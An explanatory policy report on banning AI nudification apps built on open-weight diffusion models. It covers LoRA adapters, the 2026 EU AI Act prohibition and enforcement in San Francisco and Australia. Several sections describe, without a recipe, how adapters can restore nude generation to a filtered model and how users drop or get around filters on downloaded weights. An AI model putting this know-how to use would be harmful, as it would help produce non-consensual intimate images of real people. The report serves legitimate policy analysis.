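# Banning an AI application when open general models can do the same thing

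## How an open image model becomes a banned application

A nudification tool is an app, website or chat bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. If the person is under eighteen, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and some legal definitions of CSAM also cover synthetic images that show no real child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 million unique visitors a month to nudification websites.

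Lawmakers first targeted the images and have since moved towards the software. England and Wales outlawed sharing such images through the Online Safety Act 2023, creating them through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the image generators themselves through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Minnesota passed a law against nudification services in May 2026, and the European Union has a ban with its own definition of the forbidden system. The application these laws forbid can be a thin layer over a general image model. Some general image models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, then run and alter them without further involvement from the developer, so someone who loses the application may still have the model.

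### How a diffusion model makes and edits pictures

The open image models in question are diffusion models, and their developers train them by spoiling pictures. A program takes a picture x from the training set, mixes in random noise ε at a strength that depends on a number t, and passes the noisy version, x_t, to a neural network whose job is to estimate the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

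L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

which is the average squared gap between the real noise and the network's estimate. Here θ stands for the network's parameters, or weights. They are only numbers, and a developer who "releases the weights" publishes a file of them. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, runs the network to estimate that noise, takes some of it away, and repeats. A written description steers the process: a second network turns the words into numbers, which enter the calculation at every step.

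In 2021, training the strongest diffusion models often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time, because they worked on every pixel. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate pair of networks to compress a picture into a much smaller grid and restore it, then ran the diffusion inside that grid. Shrinking each side by a factor of eight turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model family released in 2022, grew out of this work, and people can run it at home.

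The same kind of model can also edit photographs through inpainting, in which a person marks part of a photograph and the model fills it in to fit the rest. Photographers use it to remove a lamp post or repair a scratched print, and Photoshop sells it as "generative fill". "Undress" features use inpainting too, as Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) point out in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. The lawful edit and the banned one involve the same computation, but differ in which part of the photograph the user selects, what the user asks for, and whether the person in it agreed. Software can inspect the first two, but it can't determine consent from the pixels.

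For the application to work, the model itself must have learned from pictures what an unclothed body looks like. This is why a developer's choice of training data matters, and why researchers try to erase the concept from finished models.

There is clearer evidence of how far the ability has spread through ordinary products for face swapping, a related edit that puts one person's face on another's body. Daffalla and colleagues searched the Apple and Google stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps, and found 155 that they could test with a face and a body they chose. They tried to swap a face onto a nude body, using AI-generated people as test subjects. About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against this (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's), and none described itself as a nudification app. The audit did not test undressing, but it is fairly direct evidence that a regulator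 who looks only for apps labelled as nudification tools will miss most of the apps with the capability.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

A general model may do the forbidden job badly, or not at all. Someone can teach it the job by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Most people who customise image models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues devised it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021).

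A neural network consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W exactly as it was and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is small. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first and grows during training.

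A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 holds 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, B and A each hold 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 numbers, so the correction has 16,384 new parameters, about 1.6% of the original. For a d by d matrix at rank r, the share is 2r/d, so it falls as models get bigger. At 4,096 by 4,096, the same rank needs only 0.4%. People often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which shrinks the file further. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the saved file for the language model GPT-3 dropped from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, one base model plus a hundred small files takes about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies take about 35 terabytes.

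These small files, called adapters, are hard to govern because of their size. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) estimates that making one for an image model takes a couple of dozen photographs, a consumer-grade computer and well under an hour. The cost that once limited this work to well-funded laboratories therefore falls only on the base model's developer, who has already paid it. An adapter is a separate file that is useless alone, but anyone who has the base model can load it, unload it or swap it for another. The user can also merge it permanently into the base model, which leaves no separate adapter file for an investigator to find. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant of the method, keeps the same formula and adds BA to the base weights before use, with no extra computation when the model runs.

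Some adapters let a model generate a particular person's face, while others let it generate a type of sexual content and work with anyone's photograph. A rule may cover only one of these kinds. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that about 60% of 1,451 sexually explicit models shared on one message board were adapters for particular people, nearly all of them famous women. This is probably because older methods needed many pictures of the target. Current editing and video models can start from a single photograph, and 56% of the images and videos in the same study showed people who were not celebrities. Banning adapters of named people would do little to protect them.

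### Who holds which part of the chain

Between the training data and the finished image stand a good many companies and individuals. The fullest account of them is a map by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, who drew on more than a hundred sources, among them academic papers, journalism, statutes and platforms' terms of service. They sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into eleven categories with five roles:

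- creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces through which people use the models
- distribution: the channels that carry the images
- proliferation and discovery: deepfake-making communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- infrastructure: developer platforms, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts
- monetisation: payment processors

Their map lists fine-tuned variants under models. To see what a ban can reach, it helps to list adapters separately and follow the path from data to user.

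| Link | Who holds it | What the holder decides | What escapes the holder once people have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset compilers, the developer | Which pictures the model learns from | Further training on other pictures |
| Base model | The developer | How to train it, and whether to release it | Recall or repair of the copies |
| Released weights | The developer | Licence terms, sign-up forms | Sight of who does what with them |
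| Adapter | Its maker, often anonymous | What it adds, and whether to publish it | Copies that others have saved |
| Hub | Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where people publish and download models | Which files and demos to carry | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Rented computing | Cloud and hosting companies | Whom to serve | People with their own hardware |
| Website or bot | The operator | Price, filters, who may use it | Rivals running the same file |
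| User | One person | Whose photograph, and what happens to the result | Images already sent to others |

The biggest change comes when the developer releases the weights. Before then, or with a closed model that people reach only through the developer's own website or programming interface, the developer sees every request and can refuse it, filter the output, close the account, or change the model. After release, Mai and colleagues write, developers lose visibility. A sign-up form records who took a copy and binds that person to terms of use, but the developer cannot use it to enforce them. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters are often ineffective for open models, since whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

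A hub keeps more control than a developer does because it can delete models. How much deletion achieves depends on who has saved a copy. Nearly all the explicit models in the message-board study came through one archive that preserves models removed from other sites. Cui and colleagues, who withhold the archive's name, found that the original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them. They conclude that hubs should focus on preventing publication. But the 63% figure comes from a collection built to rescue deleted files, so it doesn't measure what share of all deleted models survives.

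It is less certain how much of the commercial trade runs on open weights. Fortune (2023) reported a finding by the research firm Graphika that undressing apps had grown more popular alongside the release of several open diffusion models, which app developers could use for free. The timing and free access make a link plausible but don't establish one. Ding and colleagues say that the apps do not disclose which model they run and that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet studied the link between models and apps. The message-board study comes closer, using a commercial detector that estimates which model made an image. The detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, and two-thirds of the videos to a single open-weight video model. But it often mistakes an edited photograph for a real one, so Cui and colleagues left the undressed photographs out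 of that count. Those are the images that define a nudification tool, and the share that open models produce is unknown.

### What the finished products offer

If the model is free, the operator of a nudification site must be selling something else. Williams (2025), in *There Are No Limits!*, examined the features, marketing, revenue and privacy policies of 29 undressing apps. According to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, Williams began with 101 candidates and dropped those that were defunct, duplicated, in Russian, or not mainly for making NCII, as well as, for ethical and legal reasons, any that did not require users and subjects to be adults. The remaining 29 are therefore likely to be more careful than the market as a whole, at least in their stated policies.

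All 29 could undress images of women, but only 12 could do the same to men. When given a photograph of a man, the other 17 returned a body with female characteristics. Williams attributes this to training data that consists mainly of women's bodies. The limitation shows how the choice of training data early in the chain restricts what the operator can sell.

Bernard also reports that 26 of the 29 apps had a free trial or free tier, and about two-thirds gave users discounts or credits for bringing in others. All but one had a privacy policy, which typically assured users that the company would soon delete the pictures from its servers. Almost half offered a takedown procedure, in some cases explicitly for people whose images had been used without their consent.

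The site's operator adds a button, a rented computer, a payment page and a stream of new customers to the open model, but no new technical capability. A ban that closes the site takes those things away, which mainly affects people who cannot install the software themselves.

### What a ban can aim at, and whom it meets

A ban on the act punishes a person for making, keeping or sharing an image, whatever software produced it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans sharing in this way and also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. US federal law does not forbid making non-consensual intimate images of adults. Laws that do, such as those in England and Wales, apply even to someone using a downloaded model in private, but the authorities will seldom learn of the offence unless the image is shared or leaked, or police seize the device.

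A ban on the tool applies to whoever builds or runs the application, and its scope depends largely on the verb in the statute. Ding and colleagues compare Tennessee's law, which covers technology designed for the prohibited purpose, with Arkansas's, which covers technology used for it. An app built for nudification that no one has yet used could fall under the first law but not the second. Coverage under Minnesota's law depends on what the service does, with an exemption for services that demand substantial skill from the user.

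A ban on the model forbids the trained file itself, but the forbidden ability may not be in any one file. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general inpainting model and an adapter for one individual, which form an NCII generator only when combined. The English law depends on what the maker intended. This protects general models, but prosecutors must prove that intent from filenames, advertisements or the place where the file circulated. As of November 2026, there had been no prosecutions to show how much proof a court will require.

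The number of companies that users of a banned application depend on varies with how they access it. Someone using a ready-made service needs its operator, the operator's host, usually a payment company, and an advertisement or search result that leads to the service. Losing any of these can cut off access. Someone using a hosted demo, which is a web page on a hub that runs a model for visitors, needs only the hub and whoever set up the page. Someone running a model on their own computer needs no one else once the download is complete.

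People can also get around this division by asking someone else to make the image. On the board that Cui and colleagues followed for 41 days in early 2026, people with no technical ability posted a photograph and a request, and people with the models and hardware fulfilled it, so nobody needed an app. They counted 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos. A small group of active producers sustained the exchange, and the most prolific made 780 items. A user who loses a service can therefore get the same picture without learning anything. But supply that depends on so few people looks like a better target for a ban on the act than one would expect from the number of downloads.

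The effect of any of these bans therefore depends on whom it could force to stop and what people could still obtain afterwards. What they could still obtain depends partly on displacement, the share of users who move to another tool when one closes. Closing a site prevents a good deal of abuse if most of its visitors would make these images only when it is that easy, even though every copy of the model's weights survives, but very little if they find another site within a day or a stranger willing to make the images for them.

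## The European Union's ban and its test for general models

The European Union mainly bans the tool and, more narrowly, the act. Both bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, which forbids a short list of practices outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two entries to that list, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Members of the European Parliament had pushed for the change. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the chatbot Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small undressing sites had, after its users made countless sexual images of real people early in the year.

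The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system.

### What the two new entries forbid

The first entry, point (ba), covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. It covers altering existing material as well as generating new material. The wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and to relate to the particular generation or manipulation. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph therefore does not count as consent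 to a synthetic one.

Recital 12 of the regulation defines the terms. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A depiction is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even if the setting is absurd and the body does not match the person's real one. A face swap that puts a real person's face on a stranger's nude body therefore qualifies. This matters for the many face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues found had no safeguard against such swaps.

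The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or pictures of someone partly undressed with no intimate part showing. A tool that only puts people into swimwear that covers their intimate parts is therefore lawful under this provision, even if the pictures are unwelcome. Paragraph 1b also exempts edits that neither increase the exposure nor alter the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background.

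The second entry, point (bb), covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. It applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be identifiable or real. The exception is for conduct that has a legal defence under national law. Recital 13 gives as examples the work of authorities on criminal cases, and red-teaming, in which testers check that a system complies with the ban by trying to make it produce the material.

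### When supplying or using a system becomes illegal

Without further limits, point (ba) could cover most image generators, since a determined person can get such a picture out of a great many of them. Paragraph 1a narrows it. A provider breaks the law only in one of these two cases:

1. Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make that material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

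Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one given in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. An operator who relabels an undressing site as a "photo editor" might therefore escape the first case, but the second would still apply if the site had no filters.

The second case applies only if both of its conditions are met. A model that has learned what unclothed bodies look like and can edit photographs will usually meet the first condition, so its legality depends on its safeguards. A model that has never learned what unclothed bodies look like might be lawful without a filter, because it would not produce the output without further training. The word "reproducible" presumably excludes flukes, but the regulation sets no threshold for how often the output must recur.

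A deployer's use of a system is illegal only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. Under recital 12, this includes bypassing a lawful system's filters for that purpose. It does not include producing such an image by accident, or using a badly protected program for something else, such as retouching landscapes.

The ban seems to cover anyone using a downloaded model at home. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) writes that a private person who makes a prohibited image on a home computer directly breaks the law. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which the 2026 regulation left unchanged, excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A court could hold that abusing somebody else is not a purely personal activity. Until one does, it is safer to assume that national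 criminal law applies to private users and that Article 5 may not. The practical difference may be small, because Alexandersson also expects national law to handle most such cases.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two and all other companies the higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €700 million, while a small undressing business with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. A fine of €35 million or more is a threat to large companies with general image tools, most of which already have filters. For the small operators that give the ban its popular name, an order to withdraw the system from the market is probably more serious than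 the fine.

### Which safeguards survive an open release

Recital 12 lists eight kinds of measure as examples of what a provider could use, so no provider has to adopt all of them. Some are properties of the weights, while others need software or staff around the model. This difference matters a lot once the developer has published the weights.

| Safeguard in recital 12 | Where it operates | After someone downloads the weights |
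|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Training set | Its effect stays in the weights until further training undoes it |
| Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests | Weights | Its effect stays in the weights until further training undoes it |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Software around the model | The user can leave it out |
| Runtime guardrails on prompts | Software around the model | The user can leave it out |
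| Content classification and filtering | Software around the model | The user can leave it out |
| Usage restrictions | Licence or account rules | The terms still bind, but the developer can't see breaches |
| Abuse detection | The provider's servers | It stops, because requests no longer pass through them |
| Notice and action, meaning a channel for reports and a duty to deal with them | The provider's staff | Reports can arrive, but the developer can't alter existing copies |

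A company that runs its model behind a website can use all eight, but a developer that releases open weights can use only the first two and depends on whoever runs the model to use the rest voluntarily.

Under Recital 12, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The article itself is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A filter that stops 95 attempts out of 100 might satisfy the recital but not the article, and neither sets a numerical threshold. The state of the art also changes. A website owner can install a better filter next year, but when the developer of an open model releases a version with better safeguards, the old version stays in circulation.

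The regulation makes a limited allowance for open release. If people get round a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)", so a developer who cannot recall copies probably need not try. The duty to build in safeguards before release does not mention open source. It requires only measures that are reasonable "for the specific AI system". An open developer could use that wording to argue for a lower standard, but the regulation does not expressly provide one.

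### Whether a file of weights is an "AI system"

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into other software, so on this reading, publishing the file alone falls outside Article 5. Alexandersson also thinks it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as it covers supplying a finished system.

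The ban may still apply to developers who release a model rather than a complete system. Paragraph 1a lists training and architecture among the features that can make a system illegal, and recital 12 lists data cleaning and refusal training among the safeguards. A model developer decides all of these before any interface exists. The recital also refers to open-source releases, which shows that legislators expected some of them to fall under the ban. Moreover, developers seldom publish weights alone. They usually add code that runs the model, and often a demonstration page, which may be enough to make the release a system.

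However, the fines are heavy, some penalties may be criminal in nature according to recital 15, and courts tend to read penal rules narrowly. Perhaps the most likely result is that a package that runs as supplied counts as a system and a lone file does not. That would give developers an awkward incentive to publish less, since they could stay outside the ban by leaving out both the interface and the filter.

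The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by the ban in Article 5, a point Alexandersson also makes. A separate exemption relieves developers of open general-purpose *models* of some other obligations. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives its conditions: a free and open licence, no monetisation, and public information on the model's architecture, parameters and use. Meeting them does not affect whether a system built on the model breaks the ban.

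Two other definitions in the Act could matter as much as the meaning of "system". Under them, placing something on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to attract customers is presumably acting commercially, but a hobbyist who posts an adapter under a pseudonym may not be. The words "for the first time" are hard to apply to older models. Developers published some of the most widely copied weights years before the ban, and it is unclear whether a download in 2027 counts as a new placing on the market or the continuation of an old one.

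### A dedicated site built on an open model

Suppose an operator takes an open image model, adds an upload button and a payment page, and advertises that the site undresses people. The operator is the provider, and the site is a system under any interpretation. The advertising establishes the site's intended purpose, so an authority need not examine the safeguards. If the operator runs the model for its customers, it is probably also the deployer. A customer who uploads a classmate's photograph uses the system too, but may not count as a deployer because the use is personal. The developer of the base model is not the provider of this site, and its release needs a separate assessment.

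The main unresolved issue is consent. Recital 12 leaves room for systems intended to make intimate images of real people if they are provided to users with means for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent". The regulation doesn't specify what would meet this standard. A box for the uploader to tick would hardly be enough, since it gives the operator no information about the person in the photograph. Alexandersson objects that the tools can hardly establish whether consent exists, but a site could require the person depicted to confirm their identity and agree. This would be expensive but possible, and it would end most of the trade in pictures of classmates and colleagues.

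The law is therefore clearest here, but it is difficult to enforce against operators who are hard to find or outside the Union. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

### An open image editor that complies with a plain request

In this case, a developer publishes an unfiltered general model for ordinary photo editing, and the model undresses people when a user simply asks. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face did this.

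If the developer has released a system, the developer is the provider, and the second case in paragraph 1a applies almost word for word. A plain request involves no technical modification, and anyone can repeat it. With no safeguards in place, the question of how good they must be does not arise. Innocent intention does not help the developer here, although it would under the English law on image generators. A licence clause that forbids abuse is a "usage restriction" in the sense of recital 12, but it would be hard to show that such a clause alone makes abuse much less likely.

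The deployer is anyone who uses the editor to make the forbidden images, though personal use is again excluded. A photographer who uses it to repair scratched prints does nothing wrong, even though the provider should have added safeguards.

The first condition, whether the developer released a system or only a model, is uncertain. If it was only a model, responsibility under Article 5 begins with the first person who builds a system from it. Someone who puts the weights behind a web page for visitors has supplied the missing interface and would most naturally count as the provider, if the activity is commercial. That person could also add the filter that the developer left out, so an unfiltered model can be part of a lawful system.

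### A filtered open model that a user's adapter changes

Now suppose that the developer removed nude images from the training set, trained the model to refuse, and confirmed that no ordinary request produces the forbidden output. A user then loads an adapter that restores the model's ability to generate nude images, and uses it to make a fake nude of a colleague from a photograph.

The developer is the provider of the original system, again assuming that the original counts as a system. Its liability depends on whether adding the adapter is a "significant technical modification". Recital 12 uses the same phrase for safeguards, which must withstand foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. The developer must therefore guard against adapters, a very common way of customising image models, unless adding one counts as a significant modification.

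The regulation does not specify how to measure significance, and the possible measures give different results. The modification is small when measured by the size of the adapter, the user's effort or the time it takes to train one, but large when measured by its effect, because the model can now make an image that it could not make before.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which the CADE Project summarises, someone who modifies a model may become the provider of a model in their own right, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter for an hour uses about 0.02% of the compute of a model that took 200 days of graphics-processor time. If the same threshold defined a significant modification under Article 5, practically no adapter would qualify, and developers would have to guard against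 them all. But the threshold was made to determine who takes on a model provider's obligations, such as documentation, and applying it to Article 5 would fit badly with a recital that makes allowance for open-source releases.

Köver's view of an adapter's maker is that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it. Alexandersson goes further, describing it as illegal to upload such an adapter to a platform available in the EU. This is a sensible way to allocate blame, but it is an interpretation. The AI Act's express rule for people who modify someone else's system, in Article 25, covers high-risk systems and not forbidden ones, so the case against an adapter's maker must rely on the general definition of a provider. The earlier difficulties with that definition are worse here, since an adapter is even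 less of a complete system than a base model, and many people who share adapters don't run a business. These difficulties disappear if the maker sells a finished app containing the adapter.

The user has the forbidden purpose but counts as a deployer only if the use is professional. A private user who assembles a forbidden system at home might instead count as its provider, because "putting into service" in the AI Act includes supplying a system for one's own use. The personal-use exclusion would not cover a provider, since it applies only to deployers. No court has ruled on this, and for now Article 5 applies least certainly to the two people who did most to produce the image.

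### Who supervises which system

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, shares enforcement with national authorities. Under recital 31, it alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with exceptions, particularly in sectors that have their own supervisors. Under recital 32, the Commission also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as Grok does on X. National authorities supervise the rest, including every deployer outside the provider's corporate group.

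Köver describes supervision as a national task that the AI Office coordinates. That description fits the small undressing sites, but the recitals give the Office direct power over many of the best-known image generators. In Germany the national authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties.

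A national authority therefore supervises a dedicated site built on somebody else's model. The AI Office supervises an open image editor if its developer also made the underlying model and that model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose; otherwise a national authority does. National authorities also supervise the makers and users of adapters, even if the AI Office supervises the company that made the base model. If a release is only a general-purpose model and not a system, the Commission has exclusive competence over it under the separate rules for models, not Article 5.

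Under this arrangement, the AI Office handles established companies that are easy to find, while national authorities must trace most of the small or anonymous operators. A national authority can ask the Office to act on a system it oversees, and the Office must agree or explain its refusal within four months. On 2 December, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced that people and organisations can also complain to the competent authority or go directly to court. The same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Apple, Google and Meta about the availability of such apps on their services.

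### The argument over "reasonable and adequate"

The legislators defend the test in recital 14. The ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but they consider it closely tailored because it concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people, leaves consensual images alone, and requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures for systems not meant for abuse. A fixed list of filters would also have gone out of date quickly and would not have suited every kind of system.

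Critics still have reason to worry that "reliably prevent" is vague. Köver cites prompt blocking by OpenAI and Google as an example of existing safeguards, and adds that users can get round it. If two of the best-funded providers cannot stop every attempt, the phrase cannot mean a perfect record, and a smaller company has no way to tell how many failures the law allows. Alexandersson predicts that providers will respond to the fines by blocking too much, and that some users will move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Both predictions are plausible, but the ban is only three days old, so there cannot yet be much evidence for either. Overblocking would probably affect medical images and art. Recital 12 protects them in law, but a cautious provider may find it easier to refuse every request that involves nudity.

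Köver reports that the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by third parties. In its view, such liability would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The claim about the market has a solid technical basis. A closed provider can use any of the eight safeguards to meet a stricter standard, while an open one can build only two of them into the weights, so the same standard burdens the open provider more.

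But the argument is much stronger when a developer took precautions that somebody else undid, for example by adding an adapter to a filtered model. It does little for a developer whose image editor undresses people on a plain request, because nobody has circumvented anything. The final rules address AlgorithmWatch's concern only in part, although Köver thinks they take it into account. The protection depends on the word "significant", and a strict reading of that word would remove most of it.

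*Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, calls for full enforcement of the ban and for rules that also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, where a page about a politician links directly to an undressing tool. The researchers searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, including 46 women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. Manipulated images of eight members were live on the sites, and searches for 22 members led to gateway sites.

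The ban leaves a gap for gateway sites. The owner of a page that merely links to a tool does not supply or use an AI system, and so is neither a provider nor a deployer. The case for a new rule on open weights is harder to assess, because Article 5 already covers misuse by a professional deployer, whatever the model. Extending the ban to private users or to people who share adapters would add something, because the present text is weakest there. Extending it to the developers of base models would impose the liability that AlgorithmWatch opposes and would not affect copies already in circulation. The audit doesn't help to choose between these options, because it measured who appears on the sites and not which models made the images.

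The European Commission has so far issued only draft guidance on the new entries. It published the draft on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before the Commission had settled how it interprets "significant technical modification" or "adequate". The final version is unlikely to settle what these terms mean, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding, and authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

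## Taking websites down: San Francisco, Australia and the first days of the European ban

Dedicated nudification sites break the new European rules more clearly than any other product. Authorities outside the EU had already been trying to close such sites for two years before the rules applied. They had no ban on the tool itself, so they relied on laws about unfair business practices, child protection and the publication of images.

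### San Francisco sues the operators

In the summer of 2024, a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year of probation over AI-generated nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still online. That August, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of the 16 most-visited nudification sites. Together the sites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of the year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

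The suit relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a business competes unfairly if it breaks other laws. Chiu's office could therefore use state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography in a civil case, without convicting anyone. The office asked the court to remove the sites, bar the operators from opening similar ones, and impose penalties.

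The operators were hard to find. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) listed five companies, one individual and 50 placeholders for people the city had not yet identified. The sites were run from Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. In March 2025 the city amended its complaint to add more owners and sites.

According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California by 2 June 2025. One defendant, Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction that bars the company and its owners from running any site of this kind, even at a new address. Some domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and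 administer web addresses, also helped take sites down. They can disable an address even if nobody has found the site's owner.

Progress then slowed. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in the interview *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served court papers on eight defendants by February 2026. Two had settled, and Chiu expected at least three more to lose by default judgment, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond. The city was still trying to serve another defendant a year and a half after the suit began. Eleven sites had shut down "at least in California", up from ten sites eight months earlier.

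Eleven sites are about two-thirds of the original 16, or half of the 22 in the interview's title. Chiu was speaking of the sites the city "initially went after", which suggests that 16 is the right total. But some of the eleven may only have blocked Californian visitors, and neither the interview nor the 2025 announcement gives the number of sites that came back under another name, or their traffic after the closures. The suit clearly took down some sites, but its effect on the amount of abuse is unknown.

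*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (Daily Journal, 2025) reports that legal experts think the litigation could provoke broader free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Settlements and default judgments leave the free-speech argument untested because nobody contests the case, so a defendant with money and a good lawyer could still raise it.

The city's lawyers knew they could not take the underlying models out of circulation. In a passage of the complaint quoted by KQED, they wrote that developers may add safeguards to new releases of open models, but that earlier releases and versions fine-tuned for pornography "continue to circulate online". The injunction stops Briver from running a site, but anyone else with the same model files can open one.

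Chiu expected a default judgment against Itai Tech, among other defendants, but in Britain the company blocked visitors with UK internet addresses shortly after Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating it for lacking age checks. Ofcom still fined it £50,000, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. An operator loses little by blocking one country, since it can keep its customers everywhere else.

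### Australia gets services to withdraw

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also targeted a UK company. In September 2025 it sent the company a formal warning because people had used its nudification services to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The warning relied on an industry standard under the Online Safety Act that requires companies to take meaningful steps against child sexual abuse material. The company's marketing had offered "schoolgirl" images and the undressing of "any girl", which weakened any defence that it could not have foreseen this use.

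eSafety announced that by November the company had blocked Australians from its three services, which had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month. This took about two months, while the first settlement in San Francisco took nine.

But the services later returned to Australia under a new owner, with the age checks that new codes on age-restricted material have required since March 2026. eSafety (2026) first used those codes in May, against a service run from Argentina that had ignored its earlier approaches. It formally directed the company to install protections for children within 14 days. If the company had refused, it could have faced civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million and notices requiring search engines to drop the service from their results.

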